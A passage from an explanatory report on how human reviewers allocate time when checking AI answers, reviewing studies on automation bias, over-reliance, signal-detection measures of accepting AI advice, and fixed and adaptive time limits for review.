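| AI decides confident statements, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides confident statements, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 |

Having people judge only the statements the AI was uncertain about raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9% and cut human time by more than half. For 1,000 statements, people who judge everything with the AI's help need about 12.4 hours and get 723 right, ten fewer than the AI gets alone. If they judge only the uncertain statements and the AI's answers are used for the rest, they need 5.6 hours and the combined total is 749 right. That is 16 more than the AI gets alone, or about 21 minutes of human time for each additional right answer.

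Showing reviewers the AI's probability added only 0.2 points on the uncertain statements, which could be chance. That makes sense, because "57% likely to be true" gives a reviewer little information. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study benefited more from quotations from sources, at least while they were new to the task.

Participants also sped up with practice, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Those who saw the AI's probability on every statement in their first block took 57.8 seconds per statement and got 72.1% right. Averaged over all positions in the session, participants with the same arrangement took 44.6 seconds and got 72.3% right. A time limit based on new reviewers' speed would soon have been too long.

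The experiment is a limited test of dividing time because participants had no fixed time budget to spread over their statements. Anyone who saved 20 seconds on a statement the AI was confident about just finished sooner. Agarwal and colleagues show that removing human time from such statements helps, but not how much accuracy would rise if reviewers spent the saved time on the uncertain ones.

### Too sure of their own evidence

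People might overrule a confident AI because they trust it too little or because they trust themselves too much. The participants did trust themselves too much. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. These mistakes were more common among people who hadn't looked anything up.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared people who saw the AI's probability with people who saw only the overall share of true statements. They used the second group to estimate how good people's own evidence was for a given amount of time and searching. They then worked out how the first group combined that evidence with the AI's probability, and compared the result with the best way of combining the two. Removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2,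 while removing the neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. The method assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis, but the large gap between the two figures makes it fairly convincing that overconfidence was the main problem.

Seeing the AI's rating made people 7.0 seconds faster on statements rated above 75%, 4.4 seconds faster on those rated below 25%, and about 1 second faster on those in between. To see how much the reduced effort mattered, the researchers estimated how often people would have been right on their own evidence alone. This fell by 2.7 percentage points for ratings below 25% and by 0.3 points for ratings above 75%, though the smaller drop could be chance. Over all statements, it fell by only 0.1 points.

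So making people spend the seconds they saved on the statements would probably have helped very little, because they lost accuracy in how they weighed what they had found. This is also why a sensible-looking time log is poor evidence that a review process works.

Professional radiologists made a different mistake in an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), which used the AI of its day. They gave the AI's information too little weight but did not overrate their own. In a simple model, a person's final judgment in log-odds is

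b × (the AI's log-odds) + c × (the log-odds from her own evidence)

If the two sources are independent and half of all items are true, the ideal weights are b = 1 and c = 1. The estimates were 0.26 and 0.87 for the radiologists, and 0.8 and 1.6 for the online fact-checkers. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and the reviewer would give it 30% based only on her own evidence. With the ideal weights, the combined probability is 63%, so she should side with the AI. The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both groups would wrongly overrule the AI.

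To correct their mistakes, reviewers like the fact-checkers need to see how often they are wrong when they feel certain, while those like the radiologists need to see how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs may trust advice but misjudge their own abilities. Two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this, so a team would have to find out which mistake its own reviewers make. Until it corrects that mistake, extra minutes on confident items may be wasted.

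### The same task with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, when these participants did their work. For the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, assess 5,000 of the statements. They then used the participants' accuracy at each AI probability to predict the results of working with the newer model.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
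| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident statements, people judge the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people judge | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, having people judge every statement would lower accuracy by more than 3 points, while sending them only the uncertain ones would raise it by less than half a point. Most of the uncertain statements lie near the edges of the 33–69% range, where people hardly do better than the AI. In a set of 1,000 statements, reviewing the uncertain ones at 45 seconds each would take about an hour and three-quarters and add three or four right answers.

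Even this small gain is uncertain, because the prediction assumes that people would respond to a probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also re-checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the answer key, and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, the model would be wrong on only about 5% of all statements. Many of its apparent mistakes would then be a reason to have an expert fix the key rather than to give reviewers more time.

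## Whether reviewers slow down when the AI is wrong

A team that lets reviewers set their own pace relies on them to spend longer on the items the AI got wrong, and on that extra time leading them to reject the AI's answer. But a reviewer may puzzle over a false sentence about a court ruling for three minutes and then accept it, or reject it within five seconds because she knows the case.

### Telling right advice from wrong

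Counting how often people reject wrong advice is not enough, because someone who rejected all advice would get a perfect score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. Discrimination is the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Response bias is a general leaning to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. Both apply to cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's own. If a person follows a share H of right advice and a share F of wrong advice, then

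d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is discrimination (not the clarity of evidence, d, in the accuracy formula) and c is response bias. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice.

Berger and colleagues analyzed ten sets of data with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they followed 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. That gives d′ = 0.43 and c = 0.63, so they could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answers. (For four of the ten sets, the researchers inferred these rates by comparing people with and without advice.)

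Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. Over 1,000 items with two possible answers, a person would therefore have 210 chances to correct their own mistake and 130 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares the average person in these data with three hypothetical people.

| Person | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | Right answers gained per 1,000 items |
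|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the data | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 45 |
| Same discrimination, no leaning | 58.5% | 41.5% | 0.43 | 0 | 69 |
| Accepts all advice | 100% | 100% | – | – | 80 |
| Better discrimination, no leaning | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 0 | 132 |

The average person here rejects most of the wrong advice but also most of the right advice, and would do better by accepting all advice. Spending longer on an item is therefore most useful if it helps reviewers tell right advice from wrong. If it only makes them more sceptical, they will catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its right answers.

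### Slowing down when the AI disagrees

Reviewers can see when the AI disagrees with them, but not whether it is wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. After each answer, participants saw whether an "AI Assistant" rated the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The median time was 4 seconds to the first answer and 7 seconds to the final one. According to the researchers, the response times are consistent with people taking longer when the AI contradicted them.

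When the AI contradicts a reviewer, though, that is a poor sign that the AI is wrong. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces, the AI was right on 76.3%, and the two agreed on 62.5%. These figures imply that the AI contradicted participants on about 49% of the faces it got wrong and 34% of those it got right, and that it was right in about seven out of ten contradictions.

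A reviewer who slowed down whenever the AI contradicted her would give extra time to only half of the AI's mistakes. On the other half, she makes the same mistake herself and has no reason to slow down. Most of the items she slowed down on would be ones where she was wrong and the AI was right. The extra time might still improve her answers, but a manager who took it as a sign of an AI mistake would usually be wrong.

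Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI stated high confidence, so reviewers may spend the least time on the AI's most confident mistakes.

### Radiologists and false findings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured how long nine radiologists took to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Each radiologist read the scans once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI marked at least one false finding on ten of the scans. The table shows average reading times and how often the radiologists rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm.

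| Readers (three in each group) | Seconds per scan, without AI | Seconds per scan, with AI | "Certainly not present", without AI | "Certainly not present", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228 | 164 | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 157 | 126 | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 154 | 118 | 63% | 63% |

The times are averages over all 20 scans, so they don't show directly whether readers slowed down at a false finding. But the inexperienced readers saved an average of 64 seconds per scan. If they had saved no time on the ten scans with false findings, they would have had to save about 128 seconds on each of the other ten, cutting those readings to 100 seconds. It seems more likely that they sped up on both kinds of scan.

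The inexperienced readers took the longest and deferred to the AI most. The very experienced readers deferred least even though they spent the least time, so knowledge probably protected them more than time did. The change in the middle group could be due to chance. Most of the ratings that rose with AI were for places the same reader had confidently cleared without it, so confidence when working alone gave little protection.

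The study made it easy for readers to trust the AI, because the researchers first showed them five correct AI findings and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Readers may also act on a false finding without believing it. Two radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it, compared with 69% without it.

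AI marks can also slow readers down when they are right. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that imitated an AI's output. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer than without it. The session with boxes always came first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

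The researchers did not analyze gaze or reading time for false boxes, but they counted how often readers accepted them. On 12 healthy images with a false box, two readers accepted one box each and the third accepted eight. The third reader was also the fastest, taking a median of about 5 seconds on images with a correctly marked lesion, while the others took 13 to 15. With only three readers, this may be a coincidence.

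### Longer looks and corrected mistakes

Kovach and colleagues also found in a regression that when people took twice as long after the advice, their chance of revising their answer was about 21 percentage points higher. That is a large difference, given that people revised only 21% of their answers. The time people took before the advice did not predict revision on its own.

Most of these revisions were towards the AI's answer, and the pattern was nearly the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Spending longer on an item therefore went with accepting the AI's advice, even on items the AI got wrong, where a team wants reviewers to reject it.

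The researchers warn against concluding that the extra time caused the revisions, since deciding to revise and moving the slider themselves take time. Review logs can also mislead for this reason. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 AI mistakes, 40 of which cite a page that does not exist. She notices each of those 40 within 5 seconds and then takes a minute to write the correction. She accepts the other 60 after 20 seconds each. In the log, she spent longer on every mistake she caught than on any she missed. But requiring her to spend a minute on each item would not help her catch more mistakes unless she used the extra time to look for something new.

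In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether students had passed a course, or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The extremely persuasive explanations made people much slower but no more accurate. The timer started only after the whole text had appeared, so the extra time wasn't spent waiting for it.

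Explanations also made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. The explanations shifted people's response bias towards accepting predictions and may have made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The analyses of response times and wrong predictions were exploratory, so their results need confirmation.

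### How advice can remove doubt

When people work without AI, the feeling that they don't know is a useful warning sign. Ackerman's participants used it fairly well to choose which word puzzles to abandon. AI advice can suppress this feeling almost completely.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

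The second experiment also measured confidence. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right answers | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

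On their own, the first two rows might only show harmless guessing, because when nothing was at stake, a wrong answer left people no worse off than declining. With money at stake, people who could consult the AI answered nearly every question and lost about 6.4 cents per question on average. People without AI lost about 1.3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

People with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the last two experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payments at every question. With payments, people with AI advice declined 7–8% of questions, up from 1–2% without payments but still far below the 39–41% declined by people who had the same payments and no AI. The results were similar whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically.

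The main limit on these results is that the AI was almost always wrong. When an AI is usually right, accepting its answer is often sensible, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses then fall by as much.

One possible explanation is fluency, or how easily an answer reads. A reviewer who checks a hard sentence unaided has to search her memory, and noticing that she is stuck prompts her to look something up or admit that she doesn't know. When a well-written answer is already on the screen, she only has to find it plausible. Checking then feels easier than it is, so she has less reason to pause.

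The experiments show that having advice available reduces "I don't know" answers and raises confidence, but they don't show that fluency is the reason. Marcoccia and colleagues mention fluency as one possibility, along with trust in the AI and a feeling that committing to an answer has fewer downsides when one is already available, but they did not test these explanations against each other. They measured answers and confidence, not time, so the idea that people spend less time looking because they no longer feel the difficulty is a further inference.

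People responded slowly to extremely persuasive explanations, which does not fit the simplest version of this idea, that smoother text always means a faster decision. But those explanations used exaggerated language, which may have made people suspicious. A better test would show the same wrong answer as a single word, a clumsy sentence and a polished paragraph, and compare how long people take and how often they decline.

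### Mistakes that give no cause for doubt

When an AI leaves something out, reviewers have no wrong statement to disagree with. In the second of two studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip, either alone or with an AI-written plan. The researchers showed people the plan after deleting three important steps from it. People who saw the plan covered more of a model answer than people working alone (55.5% against 43.5%), but they included fewer of the deleted steps (17.9% against 24.7%).

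The researchers conclude that people did not check the plan thoroughly. That is plausible, but every step in the plan could look right even though one was missing, so nothing would have prompted a closer look. People can notice such an omission only by thinking about what the plan should contain. A reviewer who checks an AI's summary against her own short list of expected points may therefore catch omissions that she would miss by reading more slowly.

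Seeing the plan also raised people's confidence in the AI. Its effect on their self-confidence was less clear. Average self-confidence was about the same with and without the plan, but with the plan, self-confidence after the task depended less on self-confidence before it. The fitted lines imply that advice raised self-confidence mainly among people who started out unsure, who also had the most reason to take a second look.

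Their confidence was still somewhat related to how complete their plans were. In the first study, where 200 people chose whether to request advice, those who requested it and felt more confident wrote slightly less complete plans. In the randomized study, more confident people wrote more complete plans and included more of the deleted steps. Advice did not detectably change either relationship. The randomized study is better evidence about the effect of advice, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

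### People who rejected wrong advice well

People can also handle wrong advice well. In a 2022 experiment, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 online workers to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven (*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*). Each worker had help from one of three AI models on 192 pictures and worked alone on 64. One model was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

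All three models improved people's accuracy. Workers paired with the weakest model did better than that model alone, so they were not simply copying it. The researchers also counted a picture as correct if either the AI or people working alone got it right, which gave a near-perfect result. Workers with AI help came close to this level. Even when these workers reported low confidence, they did much better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer.

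The researchers offer three explanations. People are experts at recognizing everyday objects, so they know when to trust their own judgment. Participants had to state their confidence with every answer, which may have made them reflect. They also saw the right answer after every picture, so they could learn when the AI tended to fail.

The experiment did not separate these explanations, but other results help to weigh them. In their second experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence after every question, and people still hardly ever declined when AI advice was available. Marusich and colleagues asked for confidence and gave feedback after each decision, yet explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions. Asking for confidence and giving feedback do not seem to be enough, even together.

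Expertise is therefore the best remaining explanation, and it also fits the very experienced radiologists. But the tasks differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive. The display may also have helped the picture sorters. When the AI's confidence was low, the display shaded several categories faintly instead of naming one, so the sorters could see the AI's uncertainty in addition to noticing their own.

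### When a reviewer's doubt is a usable signal

A reviewer's doubt is most likely to be informative if she could judge the item without the AI. A lay reviewer checking a claim about drug doses may feel no doubt, because she doesn't know what a wrong dose looks like. Regular feedback probably helps too, if it shows reviewers which kinds of advice were wrong and not just their overall scores.

Whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter too. Kovach and colleagues' participants gave their own answer first and left it unchanged 79% of the time. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people could see the AI's answer before giving their own, and they relied on it heavily. The tasks were too different to prove that the order caused this. Still, asking for a quick first answer takes little effort, and it preserves a disagreement that the reviewer might otherwise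 never notice. However, people may become too attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

A team can test its own reviewers on items with known answers. For each item, it prepares one right and one wrong piece of AI advice, with the same style and confidence score. Software randomly shows each reviewer one version and records how long she takes and whether she presses an "unsure" button. Both versions use the same item, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in time or "unsure" presses. The wrong advice should resemble the AI's real mistakes, since reviewers would spot absurd ones too easily.

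If reviewers press "unsure" on 35% of items with wrong advice and 20% of items with right advice, their doubt is a useful but far from reliable sign that the AI is wrong. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 170 answers per version, based on the earlier sample-size formula with its 25% allowance. If the two rates are equal, the button may still mark hard items, but it doesn't help identify wrong advice.

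The team also assigns short and long looks at random to test whether extra time helps reviewers reject wrong advice. It calculates discrimination and response bias for each length, using the items on which the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's. The table shows two possible results of a longer look, with invented figures and the same 210 and 130 disagreements per 1,000 items as before.

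| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | Right answers gained per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short look | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 82 |
| Long look, more sceptical | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 74 |
| Long look, better discrimination | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 | 118 |

In both cases, reviewers reject more of the AI's mistakes after a longer look. But the sceptical reviewers also reject more correct advice, and end up with fewer correct answers than after a short look. A team that tested its reviewers only on wrong advice would miss this and count the longer look as a success.

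## Setting time limits and deadlines that vary by item

If spending more time on some items improves discrimination, the team still has to get reviewers to slow down on those items and move on from the others. Software can enforce a maximum time, a minimum time or an adaptive deadline.

A maximum time per item protects the time budget, because without one a reviewer can spend twenty minutes on a sentence that nobody could settle. Oud's participants also did better when the experimenters cut off slow decisions. The limit should usually be well above the normal time for that class of item. In the audit of *AgentHop*, a limit at the median of 88 seconds would have interrupted half of the checks, while one at 228 seconds would have interrupted one in twenty. If the software submits the AI's answer when time runs out, it should record the item as unreviewed so that the log doesn't overstate how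 much people have checked.

An enforced minimum time makes reviewers look at an item for longer, because they can't submit an answer until that time has passed. Raising the maximum doesn't have this effect. A minimum can stop people from accepting advice by reflex, but it also delays those who already know the answer. A ten-second minimum on 1,000 items takes up to 2.8 hours, almost a fifth of a 15-hour budget.

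An adaptive deadline varies by item. In the simplest version, the software uses the AI's confidence to set a long or short limit before the review starts. A fuller version also adjusts the limit based on what the reviewer has found so far.

### The two-level rule

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed the simple form, and a journal published the work in 2022. They begin by splitting accuracy into two parts. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, R the share of its right answers that the reviewer ends up agreeing with, and W the share of its wrong answers that she ends up agreeing with. Then

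accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

More time tends to make people disagree with the AI more often, both when it is wrong, which raises accuracy, and when it is right, which lowers accuracy. The net effect depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose extra time lowers the rate at which people accept wrong AI answers by 19 percentage points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the extra time improves accuracy as long as the acceptance rate for right answers falls by less than about 13 points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that rate must fall by less than 1 point.

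The researchers then divide items into low-confidence and high-confidence groups. They assume that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence items and never raises it on high-confidence items. Under this assumption, every high-confidence item should get the shortest time allowed, and the low-confidence items should share the remaining time equally.

The proof compares this rule with an even split. The rule gives each low-confidence item at least as much time as the even split would, and each high-confidence item at most as much. By the assumption, each item's expected accuracy is then at least as high as under the even split, so the average is too. The rule also does at least as well as assigning the same long and short limits at random, because random assignment gives some low-confidence items the short limit and some high-confidence items the long one.

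The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the half about high-confidence items is more doubtful. Extra time never makes a reviewer who weighs evidence perfectly less accurate, but it can make real reviewers less accurate if they start from the AI's answer and drift towards their own worse judgment. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did worse than the AI on statements where its confidence was high, which makes the assumption plausible for people like them.

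A team can use two time limits without accepting the whole assumption. Extra time only has to help more on low-confidence items than on high-confidence ones, as the equal-marginal-gain rule requires, although the best split may then be less extreme. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated.

### Forty-seven people and some planted mistakes

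In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. They asked 47 online workers to predict from short profiles whether students would pass a course. The workers practiced on 15 students, seeing the right answer after each one. They then judged 36 more with an AI prediction on the screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The blocks came in random order, and nobody could move on to the next student before the time ran out.

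For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction. Workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other 28, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit.

The planted mistakes were probably easier to catch than real ones. Since the original prediction was correct, the student's profile tended to be evidence against the answer on the screen. When a model makes its own mistake, the profile has often suggested the wrong answer to it, and may mislead a person in the same way.

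### Five groups, nearly the same accuracy

The second experiment tested the two-level rule on 479 people. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven facts about each student and showed participants three more, so that participants had information the AI lacked. Half of the 40 test questions had AI confidence of at least 75%. Under the rule, those questions got 10 seconds each and the rest got 25.

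| Group | Seconds per question | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the AI's low-confidence mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI advice, equal times | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI advice, random times | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI advice, times set by confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

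The AI alone was right on 60% of the questions. The two-level rule did not detectably improve overall accuracy compared with equal or random times, with or without the confidence label.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, setting time limits by its confidence made hardly any difference until people also saw the reason for the timing. Even then, they did far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI advice, so longer limits did not undo the effect of seeing a wrong answer first.

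The experiment can't show whether the longer times were needed for the improvement from 37.5% to 43.8%, because no group saw the confidence label with equal times. The label alone may have caused the improvement. A team that wants to try the rule should include a group with the label and equal times, because a label takes no reviewer time.

Without the label, the rule may have made people trust the AI less. People in that group agreed with the AI on 84% of the high-confidence questions, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the timing led people to distrust the AI. People had the most time to find the AI's mistakes on the questions where it made the most, and may have concluded that it was less accurate than it was. The researchers did not measure trust directly, but the possibility is a good reason to tell reviewers why some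 items get more time.

### Collins's objections

In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) criticizes both experiments. Rastogi and colleagues call the tendency to stay close to the AI's answer anchoring bias, but Collins argues that people who follow advice they have good reason to trust are not biased. Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had picked practice questions on which it achieved that accuracy, though its accuracy in the tests was about 60%.

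The objection to the name is fair, but it matters less to a team that only wants to know whether time changes how often people accept wrong answers. The false figure limits how widely the result applies, though, since reviewers who know the AI's real accuracy may need less time to overrule it.

Collins also considers the statistical evidence weak. The first experiment rests on a single reported test, which barely reaches significance, and the researchers neither preregistered their analysis nor published their data. Collins suspects an error in the chart because 10% disagreement on the unaltered questions seems too low. The figure does look odd, because the AI was wrong on about a quarter of those questions, so people must have accepted most of its real mistakes at every time limit.

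The most damaging objection is that, in the second experiment, every arrangement that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often. The published figures support this. The AI was right on 60% of all questions and 70% of the high-confidence ones, so about 10 of the 40 questions were low-confidence mistakes. On those ten, people who saw the confidence label got about 0.74 more questions right, on average, than people given equal time for each question. Over all 40 questions, they got only about 0.16 more right, so they must have lost most of that gain on the other questions.

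Collins adds that people more often adjust too far from an AI's answer than too little, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people with AI help usually did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Long limits could therefore do harm when the AI really is right 85% of the time. The two-level rule is still a reasonable starting point, but it is supported more by reasoning than by these experiments. A team should measure R and W at both limits before adopting it.

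### What a clock does to reviewers

Any time limit also changes how people work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, 28 participants relied on the advice somewhat more under time pressure, with an index of reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared a time limit with a financial penalty. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. A right answer earned 50 cents in every condition, but in one condition participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn it, and in another they lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.

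With the time limit, people sped up from about 30 seconds per review to about 20 and became slightly less accurate, even though the limit should not have hurried them much at their normal pace. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, they also became worse at using the advice, correcting fewer of their own mistakes and giving up more of their right answers.

Part of the reason may be that people leave a safety margin. Miletić and van Maanen, in *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability*, gave 47 students 1.5 seconds to judge which of two circles flashed more often. The penalty for missing the deadline was three times the penalty for a wrong answer. Students who were better at reproducing a 1.5-second interval took longer to answer and were more accurate, so people who are unsure when time will run out may stop too early. A countdown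 should help, but Haduong and Smith's participants had one and still finished with ten seconds left. A team that wants about 30 seconds of review should therefore set a longer limit and check how much of it people use.

The financial penalty instead slowed people down. They took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time may barely improve accuracy on this task, as earlier research had found that people spot fake reviews only 55% of the time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants also deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, and they tended to accept more wrong advice. Reviewers under pressure to be careful can use up a longer time limit without checking any better.

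### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order in which reviewers answer and see AI advice can protect them from the effects of time pressure. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others answered first and could then revise.

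In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with a 60-second timer on each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but people could keep working. A second-best answer counted as half right.

| Arrangement | Timer | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| No AI | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice at once | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
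| Advice at once | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

("Bad advice" includes second-best recommendations.)

Without a timer, seeing the advice before or after answering made no clear difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice at once were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who answered first, but they followed more bad advice. The two groups' scores were about the same.

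The timer looks much better when judged by output. At these averages, people who saw the advice at once would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the timer and 12 without it. A timer could therefore suit a team with a long queue of low-stakes items, but it is a poor choice where a single piece of bad advice can do serious harm.

The benefit of answering first may depend on the reviewer. In an exploratory analysis of people who had worked with a timer, Swaroop and colleagues grouped them by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles, those who often followed it scored 55% when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way, but were faster when they saw the advice at once. People's tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable over the session, so software could identify those who often follow it early on and ask only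 them for a first answer on hard items. Nobody has yet tested this in a new experiment.

Professionals may react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs. They saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after recording their own. Recording their own findings first took no longer overall. It made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their first answers. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, agreeing with it less was no clear advantage.

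The effect of a time limit also depends on which step it applies to. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, while giving them less time to revise that answer usually made them rely on it less. If a team asks reviewers for a first answer, it should leave them enough time afterwards to consider the AI's advice. Otherwise they may keep their own answer only because time is short.

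Short limits can also affect items that don't have them. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. After people had worked with the timer, they stayed fast when it was off. A reviewer who has just reviewed fifty confident items at 10 seconds each may therefore hurry through an uncertain one, even with four minutes available. Putting the long items first, or in a separate session, might prevent this.

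### Pauses for people who trust the AI too much

An enforced minimum takes less of reviewers' time if the software uses it only where they are likely to accept the AI's recommendation quickly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with two kinds of ten-second delay. When a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, the software showed the AI's recommendation and then made the user wait before deciding. When trust was below 5, it displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before showing the recommendation.

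The pause after the recommendation reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The delay before it did not make distrustful users follow correct advice more often. The two delays differed in both timing and the people they affected, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. But only the pause after the recommendation gave users time to examine it, so a team that wants a minimum review time should probably start with that pause.

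### An adaptive deadline, step by step

The two-level rule sets the time limit before anyone has looked at the item. But a reviewer may settle a low-confidence item in ten seconds, or find after a minute that a high-confidence one rests on two conflicting sources. A more fully adaptive deadline uses this information. After each interval, it compares λ, the value of a minute spent on other items, with the expected gain from continuing.

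1. Before the review, the team sets λ from its computed split, an interval such as 30 seconds, and a maximum time.
2. At the end of each interval, the reviewer marks her current answer and how sure she is of it.
3. The software looks up earlier reviews of the same class of item in which people had spent as long and felt as sure. It finds how much accuracy rose after one more interval, two more, and so on, multiplies each gain by the item's stakes, and divides by the extra minutes.
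4. If the highest result is above λ and the maximum allows it, the reviewer continues for that block of time.
5. Otherwise she stops. If a second reviewer would add more per minute than λ, the software escalates the item. If not, it submits the answer with the best chance of being right.

Looking several intervals ahead in step 3 keeps the software from ending review of items like the court ruling too early. As with the time–accuracy curve, the figures must come from a trial in which software randomly chooses which reviewers continue.

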